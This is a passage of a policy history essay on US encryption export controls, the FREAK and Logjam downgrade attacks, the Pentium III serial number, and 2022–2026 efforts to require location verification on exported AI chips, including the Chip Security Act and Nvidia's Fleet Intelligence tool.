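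The courts seem to have had the most effect on the treatment of source code. Daniel Bernstein had won before an appeals panel in May 1999, and the government risked losing again at the rehearing. The January 2000 rule let programmers like him publish without a licence or a review. The rule also helped companies that sold finished programs a great deal, although the courts had done much less for them.

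Electoral politics may also have contributed. Gore was running for president and wanted support from the technology industry, which had spent years complaining about a policy closely associated with him. The timing fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with Gore responding to Congress or keeping his promise of a review.

The details of the rule suggest a negotiated retreat. The government gave up its limits on key length for private customers, where foreign competition and pressure from Congress were strongest. It still required licences for specialised sales to most foreign governments, the sales that mattered most to the intelligence agencies. It also kept the technical review, so it could still learn how companies' products worked after it stopped requiring most of them to shorten their keys.

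## What the encryption controls achieved and what they left behind

The Clipper chip failed by the government's own standard, since it never became the ordinary way to encrypt a telephone call. The export limits are harder to judge. The intelligence agencies accepted that strong encryption would eventually spread and wanted to slow it down, so the end of the limits in January 2000 does not prove that they failed.

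### Delay as the aim

Clint Brooks, an NSA official who had promoted key escrow, later wrote that the NSA had worked with American allies for years to keep commercial encryption "at a level where we could break into it" if terrorists or foreign adversaries used it, according to a mailing-list post, *NSA's Clint Brooks retrospective on key escrow*. Brooks also recalled the NSA's director saying in 1998 that the agency had long managed to plug the leaks, but "the dike is about to break open". If Brooks remembered the date correctly, the director thought the policy had held until about a year before the government gave it up.

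Some of the agencies' opponents also thought the policy had worked. Blaze writes that the threat of being refused an export licence was enough to discourage companies from putting strong encryption into their products and standards. He adds that engineers were designing the foundations of the web at the time, and that users have lived with the results ever since. Banisar, in *Stopping Science*, credits the NSA, the FBI and the Justice Department with setting government policy on surveillance despite opposition from Congress and the public. Critics had a reason to exaggerate the effect of the controls because they were complaining about it, but the National Research Council and the FBI had also concluded that the controls slowed the spread of encryption.

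The length of the delay depended on the product. The 40-bit limit on mass-market software lasted from July 1992 until January 2000, with exceptions from 1997 for home banking and from 1998 for 56-bit products. Netscape introduced SSL only in the mid-1990s, so the rules can have held back strong encryption in exported browsers for about five years at most. They hardly delayed PGP. An estimate of about a decade is therefore too high for the products that mattered most, although earlier restrictions may have discouraged companies from developing some products.

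Histories focused on the spread of encryption itself are less favourable to the controls. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, an academic study of why key escrow failed, describes the rules of the early 1990s as "increasingly ineffective in preventing cryptography's propagation". Technology Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* treats the whole half-century of American encryption regulation as a failure. These verdicts are compatible with the controls having delayed strong encryption in browsers and office software, because anyone who looked for it in 1996 could find it, while most people used whatever came with their computers.

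### What happened after the limits ended

Once the controls were gone, strong encryption spread quickly on shopping and banking websites but not in private messages, which suggests that the controls had not been the main obstacle there. Kehl and colleagues point to the growth of online banking, bill payment and medical records as evidence that opponents of the controls had been right about the economic benefits. Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, notes that large e-mail providers left tools like PGP out of their standard services. Whittaker, the president of Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, blames a business model in which companies earned money by collecting data about their users.

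Apple did not announce full encryption by default on its phones until September 2014, and Google followed a few days later. The export limits had ended in 2000, so they cannot explain the wait of more than 14 years that followed. Some of the delay in the 1990s probably also came from weak demand and companies' own priorities, so the limits were only partly responsible for it.

The agencies seem to have lost little at first when the controls were removed. According to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, the damage to intelligence collection was minimal because very few people used encryption, which cost extra, was difficult to set up and slowed computers down. Meanwhile, the spread of the Internet gave the agencies a "golden age" of interception. This weakens the case for the controls, because they can't have been protecting much by the end if removing them did so little harm.

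Blaze wrote in 2011 that the latest federal report listed 3,194 police wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. He thinks they had learned to collect messages or keys from the computers at either end, where the text is unencrypted. The figures do not cover foreign intelligence, the main reason for the export limits, and they predate phones that encrypt their contents by default.

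The NSA also found other ways to keep its access. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the agency began to shift in the mid-1990s from trying to delay encryption in domestic networks to helping secure them. Yet in the 2000s the agency promoted an algorithm that was insecure, at least against the NSA. Whittaker describes BULLRUN, a secret programme the agency started in 2000 to seek data from technology companies and use other means to weaken encryption where it could not get access. The NSA allegedly paid RSA, the company whose ciphers had been part of the 1992 export deal, $10 million to put a vulnerability into its software.

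Nobody outside the agencies can say whether the delay was worth its cost, because the intelligence gained from 40-bit keys remains secret and the estimates of lost sales were mostly guesswork. The controls also left weak encryption in software around the world, and in 2015 researchers measured how much remained.

### FREAK: a weak key the browser did not ask for

In the 1990s, a website might have American visitors whose browsers used strong keys and foreign visitors whose browsers could use only export-grade ones. The designers of SSL therefore let the browser and the server negotiate which kind of encryption to use. Many servers kept the export-grade option after the limits ended, but engineers did not worry much because modern browsers no longer requested it.

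In March 2015, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced an attack called FREAK, which could force a connection back to export-grade encryption. It used the old 512-bit limit on RSA, a common public-key method. An RSA public key contains a very large number, and anyone who can factor it (find the prime numbers that multiply to give it) can work out the private key. Matthew Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, explains the steps:

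1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit public key, signed to prove that it comes from the real site.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the short key even though it did not ask for one.
5. The attacker factors the key, recovers the secret from which the session key is computed, and can then read or alter everything sent.

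Factoring a key took about 7.5 hours and cost $104 in rented computing time. Within a year, this had fallen to under four hours and $75. That was still far too slow to do during a single visit to a website, but an attacker could factor the key in advance because the widely used Apache server software generated one export-grade key at startup and reused it until the next restart. One factored key therefore exposed every vulnerable connection to that server, possibly for days or weeks.

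On 3 March, the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade RSA, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). Among the million most popular domain names, 9.6 percent of servers offering encrypted connections did. The first figure is much higher largely because it includes many servers belonging to content delivery networks, companies that host copies of other organisations' sites. That figure fell to 6.5 percent once these companies began to change their settings.

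The sites at risk included those of the White House, the tax authority and the NSA. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website, which an outside company, Akamai, hosted, so they did not break into the agency's own systems. Visitors were in danger only if their browsers also had the bug. Internet Explorer, Safari and some versions of Chrome had it, but Firefox and Chrome for Windows did not.

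### Logjam: one calculation for thousands of sites

Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a similar attack, Logjam, that did not need a bug in the browser. It exploited the 512-bit limit on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another public-key method.

In this method, the two computers openly share a large prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. The browser chooses a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *g*ᵃ is divided by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret, *b*. Each then uses its secret and the number it received to compute the remainder when *g*ᵃᵇ is divided by *p*, which an eavesdropper cannot easily do. To break the exchange, an attacker normally has to work backwards from one of the transmitted numbers to *a* or *b*, which is called finding a discrete logarithm.

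Most of the work of finding a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime *p*, so an attacker can do that part once and reuse the result against every server with the same prime. Two 512-bit primes accounted for 92.3 percent of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week on the calculation for each prime, including 120 hours for the longest stage, which ran on a cluster of 36 machines. After that, they could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

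The attacker still had to make the browser accept the short prime. As in FREAK, he changed the browser's request so that the server would send export-grade numbers. The server signed these numbers, but the signature did not cover the type of encryption they were for. The attacker could therefore relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and most popular browsers accepted primes as short as 512 bits. Some browsers timed out after a minute, but the attacker could keep a Firefox connection open indefinitely by sending harmless warning messages.

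| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key method | RSA | Diffie-Hellman |
| Weakness that allowed the downgrade | bug in some browsers and other software | flaw in the protocol itself |
| Share of popular encrypted sites accepting export-grade keys | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Share of all servers with trusted certificates at risk | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| Preparation | about 7.5 hours and $104 for each server key | about a week for each prime |
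| Further work for each connection | almost none | about 70 seconds |

By 2017, faster software and hardware had cut the week of preparation to about two days, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) reported in an updated version of the paper.

The researchers demonstrated both attacks but did not report that criminals had used either. An attacker also needed control of a network the victim was using, such as a public wireless connection. The direct harm may have been small, but it reached Americans whom the export rules were never meant to restrict, 15 years after companies had stopped needing the weak keys. The government had chosen a key length that it expected only an agency like the NSA to be able to break, but by 2015 a university researcher could break it using computing power bought with a credit card.

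The controls were not the only cause. Software developers had left the weak option in place for years, and some had added to it. The most common 512-bit prime first appeared in Apache in 2005, five years after the limits ended. Someone still had to find and remove each old setting, and until FREAK there was little reason to hurry. Adrian and colleagues blame the complexity that the export rules had forced into the protocol, and recommend against deliberately weakening encryption again. Their evidence best supports that warning for weaknesses that outsiders can exploit without a secret key. Clipper's back door required keys that the government held, so it would have created a different risk.

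The same paper suggests another way the NSA may have kept its access without export limits. Adrian and colleagues estimate that a government could do the advance calculation for a 1024-bit prime in a year, using special hardware costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Doing this for one widely shared prime would let the government read connections to about two thirds of the servers for a common type of virtual private network, which companies use to link their offices and staff. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with such an attack, though the agency could have used other methods. Companies had chosen these longer keys by following a common standard, without being forced to.

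### Where encryption products came from in 2016

Calls for back doors returned after Apple and Google began encrypting phones by default, so Schneier and colleagues repeated the 1999 survey of foreign encryption products. They found 865 hardware and software products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 (63 percent) came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany. An American law requiring back doors would have left a determined user with hundreds of foreign alternatives, many of them free.

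The 1999 survey had listed 805 foreign products, but the two teams searched in different ways and neither could find everything, so the lower number in 2016 does not show that foreign supply had shrunk. The 2016 survey does show that foreign developers were still making encryption products after American companies became free to compete. Both surveys counted products, not users. Billions of people relied on encryption in American phones, browsers and messaging services, so a back door in those products could have affected most of the world's users while leaving most of the listed products untouched.

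### The Pentium III serial number

Clipper and export-grade software both weakened the secrecy of messages. Intel's processor serial number was closer to the features now under discussion for AI chips, because it identified a chip without giving anyone a key to its owner's data. In January 1999, Intel announced that each of its new Pentium III chips would contain a unique 96-bit number that software could read. No government had required it. Intel expected websites to use the number as an extra check on a customer's identity, and companies to use it to keep track of their computers.

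Within days, EPIC and Junkbusters, a company that campaigned against junk mail and online tracking, called for a boycott because they feared that websites would use a permanent number to follow people around the Internet. In response, Intel promised to turn the number off by default and provide a program to control the setting. It said that turning the number back on would require restarting the computer, but in February the German magazine *c't* reported a way for software to turn it on without the user's knowledge. Most owners could not check whether the number was really off, so Intel's concession did not end the campaign.

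Press reports that summer said Chinese officials had warned government offices that the Pentium III's serial number was a security risk. The warning concerned how officials used the computers and did not ban Intel's chips, which continued to sell in China.

In April 2000, Intel confirmed that it would leave the serial number out of its next generation of processors. The protests were probably the main reason, but the number had also lost much of its commercial value because websites could not rely on an identifier that most visitors had switched off.

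The Pentium III sold well despite the boycott. Buyers who disliked the serial number could choose a processor without one from AMD, Intel's main rival, but most buyers cared more about speed, price and compatibility. The campaign succeeded because the feature was optional and Intel lost little by removing it. If American law had required the number, Intel could not have dropped it, and AMD, also an American company, would have had to add one. Customers would then have had very few comparable alternatives.

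## Location checks for AI chips, from proposal to condition of sale, 2022–2026

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips go further than the Pentium III's serial number, because each contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity to a distant computer. Someone who rents a chip from a cloud company can use this proof to check that nobody has tampered with the software protecting their data. By 2024, researchers were proposing that governments use the same ability to check which country a chip is in.

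### Export controls and smuggled chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. The United States aimed to keep its lead in AI and limit China's military use of the technology, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The export rules of the 1990s mainly limited the strength of encryption in exported products, so a browser with 40-bit encryption could go almost anywhere. The chip controls depend much more on where a product ends up, which the exporter often does not know.

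American companies design most AI chips sold abroad, but other companies make them outside the United States, so American officials have few chances to stop a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000.

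Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence that exported chips were being diverted to unauthorised users or countries. That was already hard to believe, because Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to smuggling. The *Financial Times* also found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. By October 2026, American prosecutors and journalists had exposed more than ten diversion schemes. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, traced chips to China through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia. It also examined who owned a $4.6 billion importer that American officials were already scrutinising.

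The total number of chips smuggled into China is much less certain. A 2025 estimate put it at 100,000 for 2024, but different assumptions gave figures from tens of thousands to a million. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, enough for one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. These estimates depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50 or 90 percent.

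BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to customers overseas. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky. A tracker in a box stops being useful once someone finds it or unpacks the chips.

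BIS had already tried offering easier exports in return for location checks. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a special authorisation for approved data-centre operators, who had to be able to show that their chips had not left the destination country. This resembled the 56-bit bargain of 1996. The authorisation was part of a wider Biden-era rule, and by May 2025 the Trump administration was working to replace that rule.

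### What a chip could report or refuse to do

The proposed on-chip controls range from a rough location report to a remote shutdown:

| Proposal | What the chip does | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Location report | answers a timed signal from a known server | an approximate location |
| Usage metering | keeps a protected record of how much computing it has done | evidence of how the owner uses the chip |
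| Expiring licence | slows down or stops unless it receives a new permission | a regular chance to refuse permission |
| Remote disabling | shuts down on command | a kill switch |

Neither location reporting nor metering shuts down the chip, whatever the result. Metering is more intrusive because it tracks how the owner uses the chip. It could help a regulator spot someone training a very large AI model, but a company might not want outsiders to know how busy its data centre is.

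An expiring licence would be harder for a smuggler to evade than a shutdown command. Disconnecting a chip from the Internet blocks the command, but it also blocks licence renewals, so the chip would eventually stop working. The drawback is that honest customers would also depend on the issuer's goodwill, because the power to refuse renewal is effectively a kill switch.

Location checks could become part of a stronger control. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location. A milder version would slow the connections between chips, so the owner could still use each one but would find it harder to combine thousands of them for one large task. IAPS compares region locking to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world.

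Phones already have comparable features. Mobile networks can refuse service to a phone whose identification number is on a list of stolen devices, and an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. Supporters of location checks cite these examples to argue that the technology is ordinary. The iPhone example is less reassuring for a foreign buyer of AI chips, because the phone's owner decides when to disable it.

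IAPS focused mainly on location reports, which it described as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are. Congress has also focused on location. But customers have to consider what a future government might add, and the published proposals include region locking.

### Measuring distance with a clock

GPS can locate a chip to within about three metres, but its signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre, and IAPS reports that someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. A chip could instead report nearby mobile masts or its Internet address, but owners can manipulate those too.

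Delay-based location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the matching public key. Only that chip could have produced it, and nobody could have prepared it earlier, because the number is new each time.
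4. The server works out the greatest distance the message could have travelled.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be within the maximum distance from each of them.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies after one millisecond, it is at most about 100 kilometres away by fibre. It is probably much closer, since cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow for 150 kilometres in case the owner had built a microwave link.

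Even a loose limit can catch smuggling. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 kilometres from mainland China. If it responds to a server in the city within ten milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away if the signal travels by fibre, or 1,500 if it travels by radio. The regulator could rule out mainland China, though it would not know which building the chip was in.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A delay widens the area where the chip might be, and with a long enough delay it could be anywhere on Earth. That would not prove smuggling, but it would give BIS a reason to investigate.

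Making delay-based location checks more accurate also makes them easier to cheat. A system can narrow down a chip's location by assuming that messages travel at normal Internet speeds, which are well below the speed of light. Someone with a private, uncongested fibre line could then answer faster than expected and make a distant chip seem close. IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions.

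The smuggler could also extract the secret key and put it in another computer near the landmark. James Petrie, a computing-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip and very difficult to remove. A determined government might still have the tools to extract it. Clipper's designers also relied on keys being hard to extract from the chip.

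The location check does not give the landmark server access to the owner's data. The chip signs only a random number, and the exchange reveals only the chip's identity and roughly where it could be.

### CSET on cost and limits

The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They considered physical inspections, sending chips in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which they call ping-based location verification, met all four criteria.

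The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two on cost. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. A result this consistent probably does not depend on one doubtful number, though it could still be wrong if every scenario relied on a wrong assumption about how smugglers would respond.

Earlier cost estimates were low. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates may differ because ruling out a few countries takes fewer landmarks than locating chips anywhere in the world.

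Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips. The figures in rebuilding.tech imply a price of $25,000 for an Nvidia H100 chip, so the most expensive server network would cost as much per year as 500 of them. But there would also be the expense of writing and maintaining the software, which would fall to chip companies, and of having investigators follow up suspicious results. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

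Location checks would mostly give the government leads. A check can show that a chip is somewhere it should not be, and an inspector can then visit the last known owner. Smugglers would also have to spend money on evading the checks. CSET concluded that location checks would improve enforcement but had "significant shortcomings" that people had paid too little attention to.

A smuggled chip does not have to respond to a location check. BIS would notice the missing response, but a chip might also fail to respond because it was broken or because its owner kept it off the Internet for security. A missing response is informative only if someone has a record of where each chip should be and whether it should respond. CSET therefore recommends making one organisation responsible for this record, even when a chip changes hands. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

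Location checks are also imprecise. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably tell nearby data centres apart. They do not show who is using a chip, either. A Chinese company could rent computing power in Malaysia over the Internet, and every chip involved would pass the check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying the user and the use as separate tasks from verifying the location.

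The chip could sign its reply in ordinary software, firmware or new hardware. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical account from a free-market think tank, describes CSET's comparison of these options. Signing in software is cheapest but least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but could not be added to chips already in use. CSET recommended changing the firmware, which companies can update on existing chips, although some controlled chips lack the protected area that this would use.

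R Street objects that connecting this protected area to a network of landmarks would give hackers a new way to attack the chips and would defeat the area's purpose. The first concern is reasonable, since any new code that handles outside messages may contain mistakes. The second is overstated, because the protected area already produces signed statements so that distant computers can check the chip, and answering a landmark would be a similar task. R Street also warns that attackers could overload the landmark servers, which is plausible, but such an attack would interrupt the checks without exposing customers' data.

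Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025 that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, because chips are buried inside servers and complicated data centres. By late 2026 Nvidia had a location tool running on more than 100,000 GPUs, which largely answers the doubt about scale. But most of the customers had chosen to use the tool, so this does not show how well the checks work against an owner who is trying to cheat.

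### The Chip Security Act gets longer and slower

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a version in the House of Representatives six days later. The bill would have required controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location within 180 days of it becoming law. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation. The bill did not prescribe a particular technology or require a kill switch.

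Critics called 180 days unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. That objection is strongest for chips without a suitable key. For chips that already have one, IAPS estimated that a firmware update could take as little as six months, which would still have used the full 180 days.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore location verification. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, two trade groups, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress passed a law.

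Redrafts that year addressed the fear of remote shutdowns. By December 2025 the bill stated that it should not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for the bill, says that the text explicitly forbids these features. The text only said that the bill did not require them, so it may still have allowed them. The Center also stressed that companies could use on-site audits, which would suit data centres that are not connected to the Internet.

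In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text that gave the Commerce Department one year instead of 180 days to impose the requirement. Audits and location pings were among the mechanisms that could satisfy it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) attributes the longer deadline to industry pressure, but presents this as an assumption. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticizes the audits more convincingly. The text called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler who knew the date could arrange for the right chips to be there.

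Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a longer version on 28 June. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan and one of the original House sponsors, wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. His amendment starts with an assessment, much as the trade groups had asked:

| Time after the law takes effect | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
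|---|---|
| Immediately | begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | issue a final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then annually for 3 years | assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after such an assessment | require stronger mechanisms, if it thinks them appropriate |

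If the president signed such a law at the end of 2026, the requirement would not have to be in place until the end of 2027. The department would have about three months between the proposed regulations and the final rule to read public comments and revise its plans.

The assessment could also weaken the requirement. The March text required the department to secure exported chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text limits that duty to what is consistent with the recommendations from the department's own assessment, and those recommendations must be technically feasible, cost-effective and good for American technological leadership. A department that did not want on-chip checks could recommend audits instead.

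Four kinds of mechanism would count:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's approved site;
- regular statements by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable organisation that it can account for all the chips, with extra conditions on how American companies control them;
- location pings through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- anything else that the department considers able to show, with significant confidence, that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

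An American cloud company with data centres abroad might therefore meet the requirement without pinging any chips. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of smuggling. The amendment covers AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary processors. It sets no requirements for chips inside the United States.

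It offers limited protection against kill switches. Nothing in the section should be read to "direct" the commerce secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. When considering stronger mechanisms later, the department would also have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. But the first provision does not prohibit the secretary from requiring the listed measures under another law, and a separate clause preserves the secretary's other enforcement powers. A foreign customer who wants a guarantee against remote shutdown would need a clearer prohibition.

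The amendment would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or exporting the chip to supply the details. The department could also make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, after giving them a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs.

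Every year the department would compare foreign AI chips with American ones. It could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if its existing export powers had not dealt with foreign chips that escaped the rule. The secretary would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. This test would be hard to pass, but the department would have to consider foreign availability, which Clinton's 1996 order let officials disregard for encryption.

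In July 2026, the Senate was reportedly also going to include the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills in its defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In November, negotiators were still discussing whether and how to include the chip measure in the final package.

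On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes *Politico*, which called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members wanted in the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal then, and its deadlines and exemptions could change again before a final vote.

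### Nvidia makes tracking a condition

Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that a system for reporting a chip's location was technically feasible, but it did not endorse the bill. It objected publicly that such features would make foreign customers distrust its chips.

Nvidia seems to have been more accommodating in private. On 12 November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the company had told Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically doable. Newsroom America's summary of the report noted that the industry had opposed the bill. This is a supporter's account of a private conversation, but it is consistent with what Nvidia had said about feasibility the year before. The company's dispute with Congress was mainly over whether to require the checks and how they would affect sales, not whether engineers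 could build them.

Nvidia also introduced its own tool in 2025, Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. It uses server data and response delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

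On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the US whose main business is renting out GPUs. Customers will use the tool to show BIS auditors where their chips are. The announcement referred to "possible smuggling and diversion", whereas Huang had claimed in 2025 that there was no evidence of any.

Political pressure probably explains much of the timing. Huang was due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee three days later, while Congress was deciding what to put in the defence bill. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department had also announced a rule on remote access to chips, because Chinese users could get around export controls by renting computing power in third countries. Nvidia said it would apply that rule worldwide. In *Nvidia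 To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expected the changes to matter most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Smugglers are known or suspected to have sent chips through those countries.

The new condition applies to only some of Nvidia's foreign customers. It does not mention American cloud companies, foreign universities or ordinary businesses that buy their own servers. Nvidia did not say when the condition takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News, citing another outlet, reports that Fleet Intelligence's signed self-reports work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Researchers have demonstrated a timed location check on the older H100, so Fleet Intelligence may not use all the capabilities of existing chips.

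Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Many smuggled chips went to shell companies, which would not have signed up for a voluntary tool. The new requirement could make smuggling through shell companies harder if Nvidia notices when a customer's chips stop reporting and refuses to sell that customer more. But a reseller outside the partner programme might still supply the next shell company.

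Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, so it would have less reason than a regulator to look for problems. CSET had recommended that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid this conflict of interest. BIS audits reduce the problem, but only for customers that BIS has the staff to visit.

A condition of sale is easier to change than a law. Nvidia can adjust it for a country with strict privacy rules, fix a technical problem quickly or drop it if too many customers object, as Intel did with its serial number. Customers who dislike the condition can also ask AMD, Nvidia's American rival, for chips without it. The Chip Security Act would also cover AMD's exports, so Nvidia would no longer risk losing those customers to an American competitor.

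## The Clipper comparison and China's distrust of Nvidia chips, 2025–2026

Ten days after Senator Cotton introduced his bill, AI Frontiers reported that critics were comparing location checks to the Clipper chip. Nvidia made a similar comparison that August. By then the company also faced suspicion in China, where the internet regulator had just raised the possibility that Nvidia was selling chips with back doors.

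The chip was the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits for China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 15 July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in an interview that China would not get even America's third-best chips. *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that he added that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

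On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some foreign chips might contain back doors through which a manufacturer could turn on cameras or collect data. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most sensitive posts. Within days, the White House released its AI Action Plan, which included a recommendation on location checks.

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". It told the company to explain the risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

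The statement named no experts and described no test of an H20. Its claim about the lawmakers was accurate, and Nvidia had acknowledged in May that a chip could report its location. But a company's ability to build a feature does not show that it has done so. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Chinese law does not treat a summons as a penalty, and any fines would probably have been at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the greater danger for Nvidia. In 2023 the same regulator reviewed Micron, an American memory chip maker, and failed it in less than two months. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

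### Nvidia's post of 5 August

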